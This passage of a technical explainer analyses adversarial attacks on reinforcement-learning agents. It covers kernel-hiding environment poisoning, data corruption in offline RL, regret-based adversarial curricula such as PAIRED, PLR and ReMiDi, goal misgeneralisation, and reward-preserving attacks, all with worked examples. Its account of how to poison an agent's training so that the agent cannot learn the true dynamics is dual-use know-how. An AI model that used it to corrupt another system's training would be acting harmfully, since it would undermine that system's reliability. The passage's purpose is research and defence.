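$$H_2(P_e) + P_e \log_2(N-1) \ge H(X \mid Y).$$

Lu and colleagues use a slightly looser version with $\log_2 N$ in place of $\log_2(N-1)$. They also give a weakened version that replaces $H_2(P_e)$ with its maximum of 1 bit:

$$P_e \ge \frac{H(X \mid Y) - 1}{\log_2 N}.$$

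Their main example has two equally likely kernels and an attack that reveals nothing, so $H(X \mid Y)$ is 1 bit. The victim can only guess, and the true error rate is 0.5. The weakened bound is $(1-1)/1 = 0$, so it gives the attacker no guarantee. The version with $\log_2 N$ becomes $H_2(P_e) + P_e \ge 1$, so $P_e$ is at least about 0.23. The standard version becomes $H_2(P_e) \ge 1$, which gives exactly 0.5. Scarlett and Cevher warn that the weakened form is meaningless with only two candidates. With many candidates, the choice of bound matters much less, as the table shows for attacks that reveal nothing.

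| Equally likely kernels | Weakened bound on $P_e$ | Version with $\log_2 N$ | Standard version (exact here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 1,024 | 0.90 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

### What one missing bit costs

Lu and colleagues tested the attack on a problem with three states in a circle and three actions: left, right and stay. Staying in the best state earns 0.95 per step, and no other move earns more than 0.2. Under kernel $X_1$, the actions do what their names suggest. Under $X_2$, "left" moves the agent right, "right" makes it stay and "stay" moves it left. The two kernels are equally likely to be the true one, and the attacker shows each with probability 1/2 regardless of which is true.

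Lu and colleagues report that the victim's best response is a compromise between the two optimal policies, with a regret of 3.84, about 44.3% of the value without an attack. Their absolute figures are a little low, apparently because they stopped the calculation before the values converged. With a discount factor of 0.9, earning 0.95 at every step is worth 9.5, but they list 8.658. Solving the equations exactly gives the regrets below.

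| Victim's policy | Regret if $X_1$ is true | Regret if $X_2$ is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for $X_1$ | 0 | 8.40 | 4.20 |
| Compromise | 0.85 | 7.74 | 4.29 |
| Optimal for $X_2$ | 8.95 | 0 | 4.48 |

By this measure, the victim does slightly better by committing to $X_1$ than by compromising. The percentage hardly changes, at 44.2% (4.20 out of 9.5).

The theorem guarantees far less. A policy can differ from the optimal one by as little as one wasted step, which loses 0.77, so $\epsilon$ can be at most 0.77. Even with the true error rate of 0.5, the bound is only about 0.38. It is low because it treats every mistake as if it were the smallest one, whereas a victim that wrongly commits to $X_1$ loses 8.40.

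The comparator is fixed, so expected loss and regret rank attacks identically from any one starting state. Small differences can arise because Lu and colleagues define regret using the worst starting state separately for each kernel. For example, the compromise has higher regret than the policy for $X_1$, even though its expected value is higher from two of the three states.

Regret measures only the harm that B suffers from not knowing the true dynamics. If A's air defence would destroy half of B's drones however B flew them, regret excludes those and counts only the drones that B could have saved by knowing the dynamics. Decision theorists call this quantity the expected value of perfect information.

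### Attacks on a budget

In another experiment on the same problem, showing $X_2$ when $X_1$ was true used 1.5 units of the attacker's budget, and the opposite substitution used 2. An attacker that directly maximised regret reached the highest possible regret at an average budget of 0.711, while one that minimised mutual information reached it at 0.7285.

Neither of these budgets is enough to hide the kernel completely. The smallest budget that would do so is 0.75 on average, because the attacker must show $X_2$ every time, which uses 1.5 in half of all cases. With a budget of 0.711, the attacker can show $X_2$ whenever it is true and about 95% of the time when $X_1$ is true. If the victim sees $X_1$, it knows that $X_1$ is the true kernel. If it sees $X_2$, it considers $X_2$ 51% likely to be the true kernel, which is too low for it to give up the policy for $X_1$. It therefore uses the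 same policy in both cases and does no better than if it had learned nothing.

Unlike regret, mutual information also counts information that would not change the victim's policy, so an attacker that minimises it uses some of its budget to hide things the victim could not have used. The difference here is only about 2.5%, so mutual information is a good substitute for regret in this problem. It would be a poor one if most of the uncertainty were about details that don't affect the best policy.

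### Tests on learning agents

Lu and colleagues also attacked agents that learn a policy directly, without first estimating the kernel. In a small grid world, a tabular Q-learning agent moved in its intended direction with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and otherwise slipped sideways. Each probability was equally likely to be the true one, and the attacker chose which to use in training by a coin flip. In Cartpole, where a deep Q-learning network moved a cart to keep a pole upright, the attacker either added a constant offset to the observations throughout training or left them alone.

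In the grid world, the random attack caused more regret than a deterministic attack that the victim could reverse. Lu and colleagues used the same kind of baseline in Cartpole and conclude that their attack significantly lowers the victim's value. This baseline is easy to beat because a victim that reverses an attack recovers most of what it lost. An attack that always showed the same setting would have been a harder test. The grid-world victim also simply followed the policy it had learned, whereas a victim that knew of the attack would have chosen a policy suited to even odds.

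In a third experiment, the attacker needed neither control over the environment nor knowledge of the true kernel. It chose one of the six possible orders of the three states at random and relabelled them that way throughout the 100 steps of data the victim collected. The six candidate kernels were equally likely and differed only in how their states were labelled, so the relabelled data fitted all six equally well.

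However, the rewards could expose this attack. In that experiment they ranged from 1.0 to 1.3 in the first state, 2.0 to 2.3 in the second and 3.0 to 3.3 in the third. A victim that knows the reward function can therefore identify the true state from each reward if the attacker falsifies only the states. To reveal nothing, an attacker has to control every signal that depends on the kernel.

### How invincible the attack is

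If an attack leaves the victim's odds exactly as they were, the training data contain no information about the true kernel, so no analysis of them can help. Lu and colleagues' claim is correct in that sense. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) had already used similar reasoning in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* to prove that some damage is unavoidable when an agent learns only from a fixed dataset and an attacker has altered a fraction $\eta$ of the records. Suppose there are 20 state-action pairs and the attacker alters 1% of the data. Some pair accounts for at most 5% of the records, so by concentrating on it, the attacker can shift its average reward by 0.2. If a rival pair is truly better by 0.1, the altered pair now looks better by 0.1. The learner cannot distinguish this dataset from a clean one in which the altered pair really is better, so in one of the two cases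 it will lose 0.1 per step.

In linear MDPs with $d$ features and episodes of $H$ steps, the unavoidable loss is of order $dH\eta$. Collecting more data does not reduce this loss if the attacker can still alter the same fraction of it. This attacker needs access to only a small part of the data, whereas Lu and colleagues' attacker must control the whole training environment.

Lu and colleagues' guarantee also depends on their assumptions about the kernels. If two kernels have the same best policy, hiding which one is true does no harm. For example, a driver choosing between two routes doesn't need to know whether rain adds 10 or 20 minutes to both. If the best policies differ but a second policy is almost as good, $\epsilon$ is close to zero and so is the guaranteed regret.

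The most restrictive assumption is that the victim stops learning once it is deployed. In the three-state problem, every action leads to a different state under $X_1$ than under $X_2$, so a single move in the real environment reveals the kernel. If the victim makes its first move as if $X_1$ were true and then follows whichever policy is right, its average regret falls from 4.20 to about 0.74. This adaptive policy also violates the theorem's assumption about $\epsilon$, because it differs from the fixed optimal policy for $X_1$ but loses nothing when $X_1$ is true.

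*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) shows how much a fixed policy can lose when the agent is unsure which environment it is in. In one test, an agent had to label a picture of clothing and lost a point for each wrong answer until it got the label right. A standard agent learned to give one label per picture, and when that label was wrong on a new picture, it repeated it indefinitely. An agent that crossed off each wrong label did much better on new pictures, although the two performed equally well on the training pictures. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for one candidate environment can do arbitrarily worse on average than the best adaptive policy.

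Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023), in *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, built a defence on this idea. During training, agents in related environments help a central server train a shared model of the dynamics. Before deployment, a poisoned agent takes a small sample from the real environment, adjusts the model to fit it, and uses the model to repair its policy. In a 3D grid world, poisoned policies recovered good performance within two episodes. They assume the server is secure and all the environments share the same basic structure.

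Even a little information can change how regret grows over a long run. Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, study a learner that chooses among $K$ options for $T$ rounds but can gather at most $R$ bits about which is best. Its worst-case regret is at least of order

$$\sqrt{KT\,\frac{\log K}{R}}.$$

With 16 options, identifying the best one takes 4 bits. Cutting the learner's information from 4 bits to 1 only doubles this bound, which still grows as $\sqrt T$. With no information, worst-case regret grows linearly in $T$. An attacker that wants lasting regret therefore has to keep the victim from learning after deployment as well, or choose a victim that would lose too much by experimenting. In the air defence example, B could experiment without losing too much by sending a few drones ahead of its main attack to test the defences.

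## Adversaries used in training, from lowest return to highest regret

Developers also use adversaries to train agents. The adversary chooses the agent's training environments so that the agent meets the ones it handles badly before deployment. The adversary's objective determines what the agent can learn.

Researchers call each possible environment a level. A level might be a maze layout, or the friction and mass in a simulated robot. Suppose an adversary can choose among three levels.

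| Level | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Nearly mastered | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An adversary that minimises the agent's return picks unsolvable levels, which teach the agent nothing. Maximising regret instead leads the adversary to pick learnable levels where the agent has the most room to improve.

Regret here compares the agent with the best policy for the chosen level, so the adversary's choice of level changes the comparator, as in the congestion attack. The agent can still train in the usual way, because once the adversary has chosen a level, raising return lowers regret.

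### Estimating regret with a second agent

This use of regret comes from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Unsupervised environment design is the problem of automatically generating useful training levels from an environment with adjustable parameters. The paper's method, PAIRED, trains a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the main agent, the protagonist, so that it doesn't need to know the best possible return.

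1. The adversary builds a level.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

On an unsolvable level both agents fail, so the adversary scores nothing. If the reward includes a bonus for finishing quickly, the adversary also has a reason to keep levels easy. For example, if the antagonist earns 0.9 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one, and the protagonist fails in both, the adversary scores more with the short maze. Once the protagonist has learned to solve short mazes, the adversary has to build longer ones, which gives the protagonist a curriculum without anyone having to design it.

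If training reaches a Nash equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly play their best response to the protagonist, the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret. Training may never reach such an equilibrium. Without the joint best response, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

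In the maze experiments, agents trained on levels with scattered blocks and then attempted human-designed mazes. PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained by a return-minimising adversary solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. The paper also tested a one-legged hopping robot against an adversary that could twist its joints. Over 300 rounds of training, the adversary's strength rose from a tenth of the robot's to the same level as the robot's. At full strength, the return-minimising adversary made the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable without such tuning.

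In an example from the paper, the objective also changes which policy the defender chooses. Policy A earns 0 on both of two levels. Policy B earns 100 on the first level and −1 on the second, which no policy can solve. Maximin return selects A because its worst return is 0, compared with −1 for B. Minimax regret selects B because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for A.

This is an instance of the earlier theorem that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level if some policy can. The theorem requires the gap between the lowest return from a success and the highest return from a failure to be larger than the range of returns among successes or among failures. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level has regret smaller than this gap on every level, because it and the best policy for that level either both succeed or both fail. A policy that fails on a solvable level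 has regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot have the lowest worst-case regret.

### Planning for a known set of possibilities

If a planner already has a list of the possible environments, it can minimise worst-case regret by calculation. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) give the example of choosing medical treatments when patients may respond in several ways. The planner has to fix a policy in advance so that regulators can inspect it. Most earlier work minimised the worst-case expected cost, which can produce policies that do badly in most scenarios.

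Their method relies on a recursion for the regret of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$:

$$\mathrm{reg}(s,\pi) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\Big[\mathrm{gap}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\mathrm{reg}(s',\pi)\Big].$$

Here $T$ gives the transition probabilities, and $\mathrm{gap}(s,a)$ is the extra expected cost of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. Because regret splits into steps this way, the planner can use ordinary dynamic programming against an adversary that picks the costs and transitions after seeing each action.

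Rigter and colleagues argue that this adversary is equivalent to one that fixes everything in advance, as long as the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest. The argument does not hold for policies that randomise. Suppose the toll on route A is either 0 or 1, and the toll on route B is 0.5. Always taking the same route, whether A or B, has a worst-case regret of 0.5. Choosing by coin flip has an expected regret of only 0.25 for either toll on A. But an adversary that sees the result of the flip before setting the toll can still cause a regret of 0.5, by setting A's toll to 1 if the agent takes A and to 0 if it takes B.

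When the uncertainties are linked, an adversary that can choose new parameters at every step is too strong. It can combine one patient's reaction to the first drug with another patient's reaction to the second, although no real patient would react badly to both. Rigter and colleagues reduce this problem by making the adversary keep the same parameters for $n$ steps at a time. A larger $n$ gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation.

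### When nobody knows the best possible return

*TRACED* (2025) points out that in most environments where developers want to train agents, they can neither list the possibilities nor calculate the best policy. PAIRED's estimate can also fail, because it gives a score of zero to any level that neither agent has learned to solve, even when both could still learn it.

Many later methods dropped the learned adversary. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates levels at random, scores each one by its estimated regret and keeps the highest-scoring ones for training. ACCEL, an extension of PLR, also makes small random edits to the levels it has kept. Both need a score that stands in for regret, and two are common:

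- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level and subtracts the return the agent expects, averaged over the run.
- Positive value loss (PVL) averages how much better than expected the agent did, and counts anything worse than expected as zero.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, explain why the MaxMC and PVL scores miss the hardest levels. MaxMC is high only if the agent has done well on the level at least once. PVL is high when results are better than expected, but on a hard level they are usually worse. In practice, both scores favour levels that the agent already solves most of the time. In their example, a maze may contain a locked door and a key. The agent can walk around the door in most random layouts, but it most needs to practise the few where it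 must use the key.

Their alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), compares the return the agent expects at the start with the highest return it expects at any later point. Suppose the agent expects a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze and 0.8 once it has found the key, but then gets lost and earns nothing. Another policy could repeat the moves that led to the key and then continue as the agent normally would, for an expected return of 0.8. The agent's regret is therefore at least 0.5, provided the environment is deterministic and the agent's expectations are accurate. The full method averages these comparisons over the run, and it outperformed the older scores in Mead and colleagues' experiments.

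The agent's expectations can also be wrong. In a maze with no route to the goal, the agent may keep expecting to find one, which gives the level a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This excludes unsolvable levels, but also solvable ones that are still too hard for the agent.

Another approach scores levels by "learnability", which is $p(1-p)$ for a level the agent solves with probability $p$. A level it solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves 80% of the time scores 0.16, and one it never solves scores 0. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score, citing earlier evidence that MaxMC and PVL correlate poorly with it. Estimating $p$ takes many more runs per level than computing the other scores.

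### Regret that training cannot reduce

Even when regret is measured perfectly, training on it can go wrong if the agent cannot see everything that matters. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for going the wrong way. It can only guess, so its average return is 0. Its regret is 1 in both mazes, because the comparator is chosen separately for each maze and always reaches the goal.

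The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, which pay 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Regret in these mazes can't exceed 0.9, so a regret-maximising adversary keeps sending the agent into the T-mazes, where it has nothing left to learn. The agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze, even though its policy already minimises worst-case regret. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Maximising learnability instead doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that guesses in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, and that success rate gives the highest possible learnability score.

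Their remedy trains the agent in rounds:

1. The adversary maximises regret as usual until the agent's worst-case regret stops falling.
2. The algorithm records the levels the adversary was using and freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on them.
3. The adversary maximises regret over the remaining levels, and the agent learns only in situations that the frozen behaviour does not cover.
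4. The process repeats until the adversary has used every level.

In the example, the agent first learns to guess in the T-mazes and then moves on to the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and never raises the worst regret on the others. The final policy still has the lowest possible worst-case regret. On the later levels, it is only the best of the policies that share the frozen behaviour, so an unlucky early choice can limit its performance there.

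"Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design" tests ReMiDi, an approximate version of its method, in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. When the agent can see which lever is correct, it earns 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. When it can't, the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing among hidden levers earns about −9.7 on average, compared with a maximum of 10, so the regret is about 19.7. With visible levers, regret can't exceed 2. PLR therefore trained almost entirely on hidden levers, and its agent did badly even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's agent did as well as PLR's on hidden levers and always pulled the correct lever when it was visible.

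In another test, simulated robots had to walk forward on some levels and guess an arbitrary action on others, with a large reward or penalty for the guess. The table shows how well each robot then walked.

| Training method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return-minimising adversary | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| Regret-maximising adversary (PLR) | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
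| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Here, maximising regret was no better than minimising return, because both adversaries concentrated on the guessing levels.

Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to produce stagnation and gave every regret-based method the exact regret. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy can often do well on every level and partly because methods with rough estimates of regret concentrate less heavily on the levels where it is highest. Stagnation may therefore become more common as the estimates improve. ReMiDi also has to know which situations can arise on each level, and this would be hard to work out in a large environment.

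### Learning the wrong goal

A skilful agent can also pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. In an example from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze. In almost all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. A mouse that heads for the corner does nearly as well in training as one that looks for the cheese, but fails when the cheese is somewhere else.

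Going to the corner is a "proxy goal". A level is distinguishing if a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall short of the best possible return by more than some amount $C$. On all other levels, pursuing the proxy perfectly also earns the best possible return. Let $m$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $M$ their share in deployment. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

The first theorem concerns training for the highest average return. If $m \le \epsilon$, some policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best average return in training but pursues the proxy goal in deployment, where it falls short of the best by more than $MC$. With $m = \epsilon = 0.01$, $M = 1$ and $C = 0.8$, the shortfall is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.8 in deployment. The theorem shows only that training could produce this policy. Whether it does depends on which policies are easiest for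 the algorithm to learn.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible, its return in deployment is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels there. This holds because, if the agent can see the whole level, one policy can play optimally on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\epsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\epsilon$ on every level, including the rare ones.

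The full guarantee requires that the deployment levels be among those the adversary could have chosen, that the reward be correct even on rare levels, and that the adversary find the level with the highest regret. If the adversary falls short of the highest regret by some amount, the guarantee weakens by the same amount. The two theorems also use $\epsilon$ for different quantities, and an average error of 0.01 is much easier to reach than an error of 0.01 on the worst level.

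If the agent cannot see the whole level, the guarantee weakens further, by the difference between the unavoidable regret on the adversary's levels and on the deployment levels. In the maze example from Beukman and colleagues, the T-mazes have an unavoidable regret of 1 and the ordinary mazes have none. This difference of 1 is more than the reward available in an ordinary maze, so the theorem gives no guarantee for ordinary mazes.

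#### Experiments in grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared random levels, PLR and ACCEL in three environments on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. For PLR and ACCEL, they used both the exact regret and an estimate based on the best return the agent had achieved on the level.

Where the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained on random levels learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. With every regret-based method, 1% was enough, and some methods needed less. In another environment, the cheese usually sat on a dish and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. Training on random levels worked there when at least about 1% of the levels distinguished the two goals. When distinguishing levels were rarer, 200 million steps with most of the regret-based methods protected the agent better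 than 1.5 billion steps on random levels. ACCEL with the exact regret was robust in all three environments at every tested share of distinguishing levels.

Each of the other regret-based methods failed when the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution fell below some threshold. PLR can replay a level only after the random generator has produced it. ACCEL can copy and edit a rare level once it has found one. When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. Some agents that had mostly learned the right goal still failed to reach the cheese in certain positions.

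The worst failure came in an environment where the mouse collects keys to open chests and earns a reward for each chest. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key worked well, but deployment levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, where this wasted time. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse here than training on random levels. An agent seldom does well by luck when chests are scarce, so its best past return was too low an estimate of the best possible return, and ACCEL filled its training set with the wrong levels. The agent learned the right goal when ACCEL used the exact regret, but the experimenters had to compare 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests for each level to calculate it.

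#### The same test with a return-minimising adversary

A return-minimising adversary gives no protection against learning the wrong goal if some levels are unsolvable. Every policy earns 0 on such a level, so every policy has the same worst-case return. By the maximin standard, a mouse that always heads for the corner is then as good as one that always finds the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that the agent's return in deployment may be no higher than its return on the worst level.

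When PLR and ACCEL used return-minimising adversaries, about 80% of the levels in the corner environment's training set were unsolvable in most runs, compared with 18% of randomly generated levels with cheese in the corner. The resulting agents had hardly learned to do anything and did badly even when the cheese was in its usual corner. The theorem shows that an agent could skilfully pursue the wrong goal, but this experiment doesn't show it happening.

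### Limiting what a return-minimising attacker can destroy

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* keeps the return-minimising attacker but stops it from making the task hopeless. Let $Q^*_\xi(s,a)$ be the highest expected return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$ under attack $\xi$, to a policy that has adapted to the attack. An attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if, for every state and action,

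$$Q^*_\xi(s,a) \ge (1-\alpha)\,Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,Q^*_{\text{none}}(s,a),$$

where the terms on the right are the highest expected returns under the worst attack in the permitted set and under no attack. If these are 20 and 100, and $\alpha$ is 0.6, then a return of at least 68 must remain achievable.

The rule thus guarantees the comparator a minimum return. In the example of the hundred trips, routes A and B normally cost 0.2 and 0.5 per trip, and an attacker could raise either to 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.6 limits the costs to 0.52 for A and 0.7 for B, which rules out the congestion that raised both to 0.9. The attacker does best by raising B to 0.7 and using false reports to steer the agent onto it, for a loss of 70. It has no reason to leave A at 0.2, as a regret-maximising attacker would, but it cannot raise A above 0.52.

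The paper illustrates the problem with a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from even severe interference in open ground, but the same interference makes crossing the bridge almost impossible. If another route is only slightly worse, the agent should learn to avoid the bridge, and it will learn this by training against strong attacks near the bridge. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, attacks there must be weak enough that the agent can still cross. A single limit on attack strength would be too loose on the bridge or too strict everywhere else, so the method adjusts the strength at each state.

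When $\alpha$ is 0, the attacker can use any attack in the permitted set. When $\alpha$ is 1, it can use only attacks under which an adapted policy could still earn the full unattacked return. Between these values, $\alpha$ determines how much return the agent should give up for safety. When the attacks reduce returns almost to the floor, a safer action becomes the better choice roughly when its advantage under the worst attack exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times its disadvantage without an attack. This multiplier is 0.43 at $\alpha = 0.3$ and 1.5 at $\alpha = 0.6$. In a small grid world with dangerous cells, an agent planning for the worst attack did not go to the goal, while one planning with $\alpha = 0.3$ reached it.

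The rule is weak when the permitted attacks can destroy all reward everywhere. The worst case is then equally bad for every action, so the constraint leaves the actions ranked as they were without an attack. The agent may learn to recover from interference, but it has no reason to prefer a safer route.

With neural networks, the best adapted policy and the returns in the formula are unknown, so the method uses an older copy of the agent and learned estimates instead. It therefore preserves the chosen fraction only approximately. The experiments took a trained HalfCheetah agent and trained it for another 30 million steps with falsified observations. Agents trained with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well across a wide range of attack strengths, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained against one fixed strength did well only near that strength. Training with random strengths gave broader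 protection, but those agents scored lower than the $\alpha = 0.6$ agent both with and without an attack.

This is limited evidence, from one robot and three training runs per setting. The experiments also left out attacks on the dynamics, the ones that can make a task physically impossible.

### What each objective guarantees at deployment

An agent with the highest worst-case return gets at least that return, in expectation, in every environment the adversary could have chosen. An agent with the lowest worst-case regret has an expected return within that amount of the best possible in each of those environments. Both guarantees assume that training found the optimal policy, and neither covers environments outside the adversary's set.

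Suppose a rescue robot may have to work in calm weather, where the best possible score is 100, or in a storm, where it is 45. The developer has two policies to choose from.

| Policy | Calm | Storm | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| Ambitious | 100 | 30 | 30 | 15 |

Minimax regret selects the ambitious policy, which gives up 15 points in a storm to gain 50 in calm weather. If any score below 40 means losing the robot, this is the wrong choice, because regret gives those 15 points the same weight as any others. The regret guarantee still implies a minimum score, equal to the lowest best possible score across weather conditions minus the worst regret, here 45 − 15 = 30. Maximin return always guarantees a minimum at least as high, here 45.

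Maximin return is therefore the better objective when performance must stay above a fixed level, as in the surgery example from Villin and colleagues. It works only if the agent's choices still affect its return in the worst environment in the set. Adding one unsolvable environment to the robot's set would reduce the worst-case return of both policies to 0, so they could not be compared by maximin return. A developer who needs a minimum return has to remove such environments or limit the adversary's strength. If several policies meet that minimum, the developer can choose the one with the lowest worst-case regret.

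Reward-preserving training gives neither guarantee. The fraction $\alpha$ ensures that a good policy exists for each attack used in training, but the agent still has to learn it.
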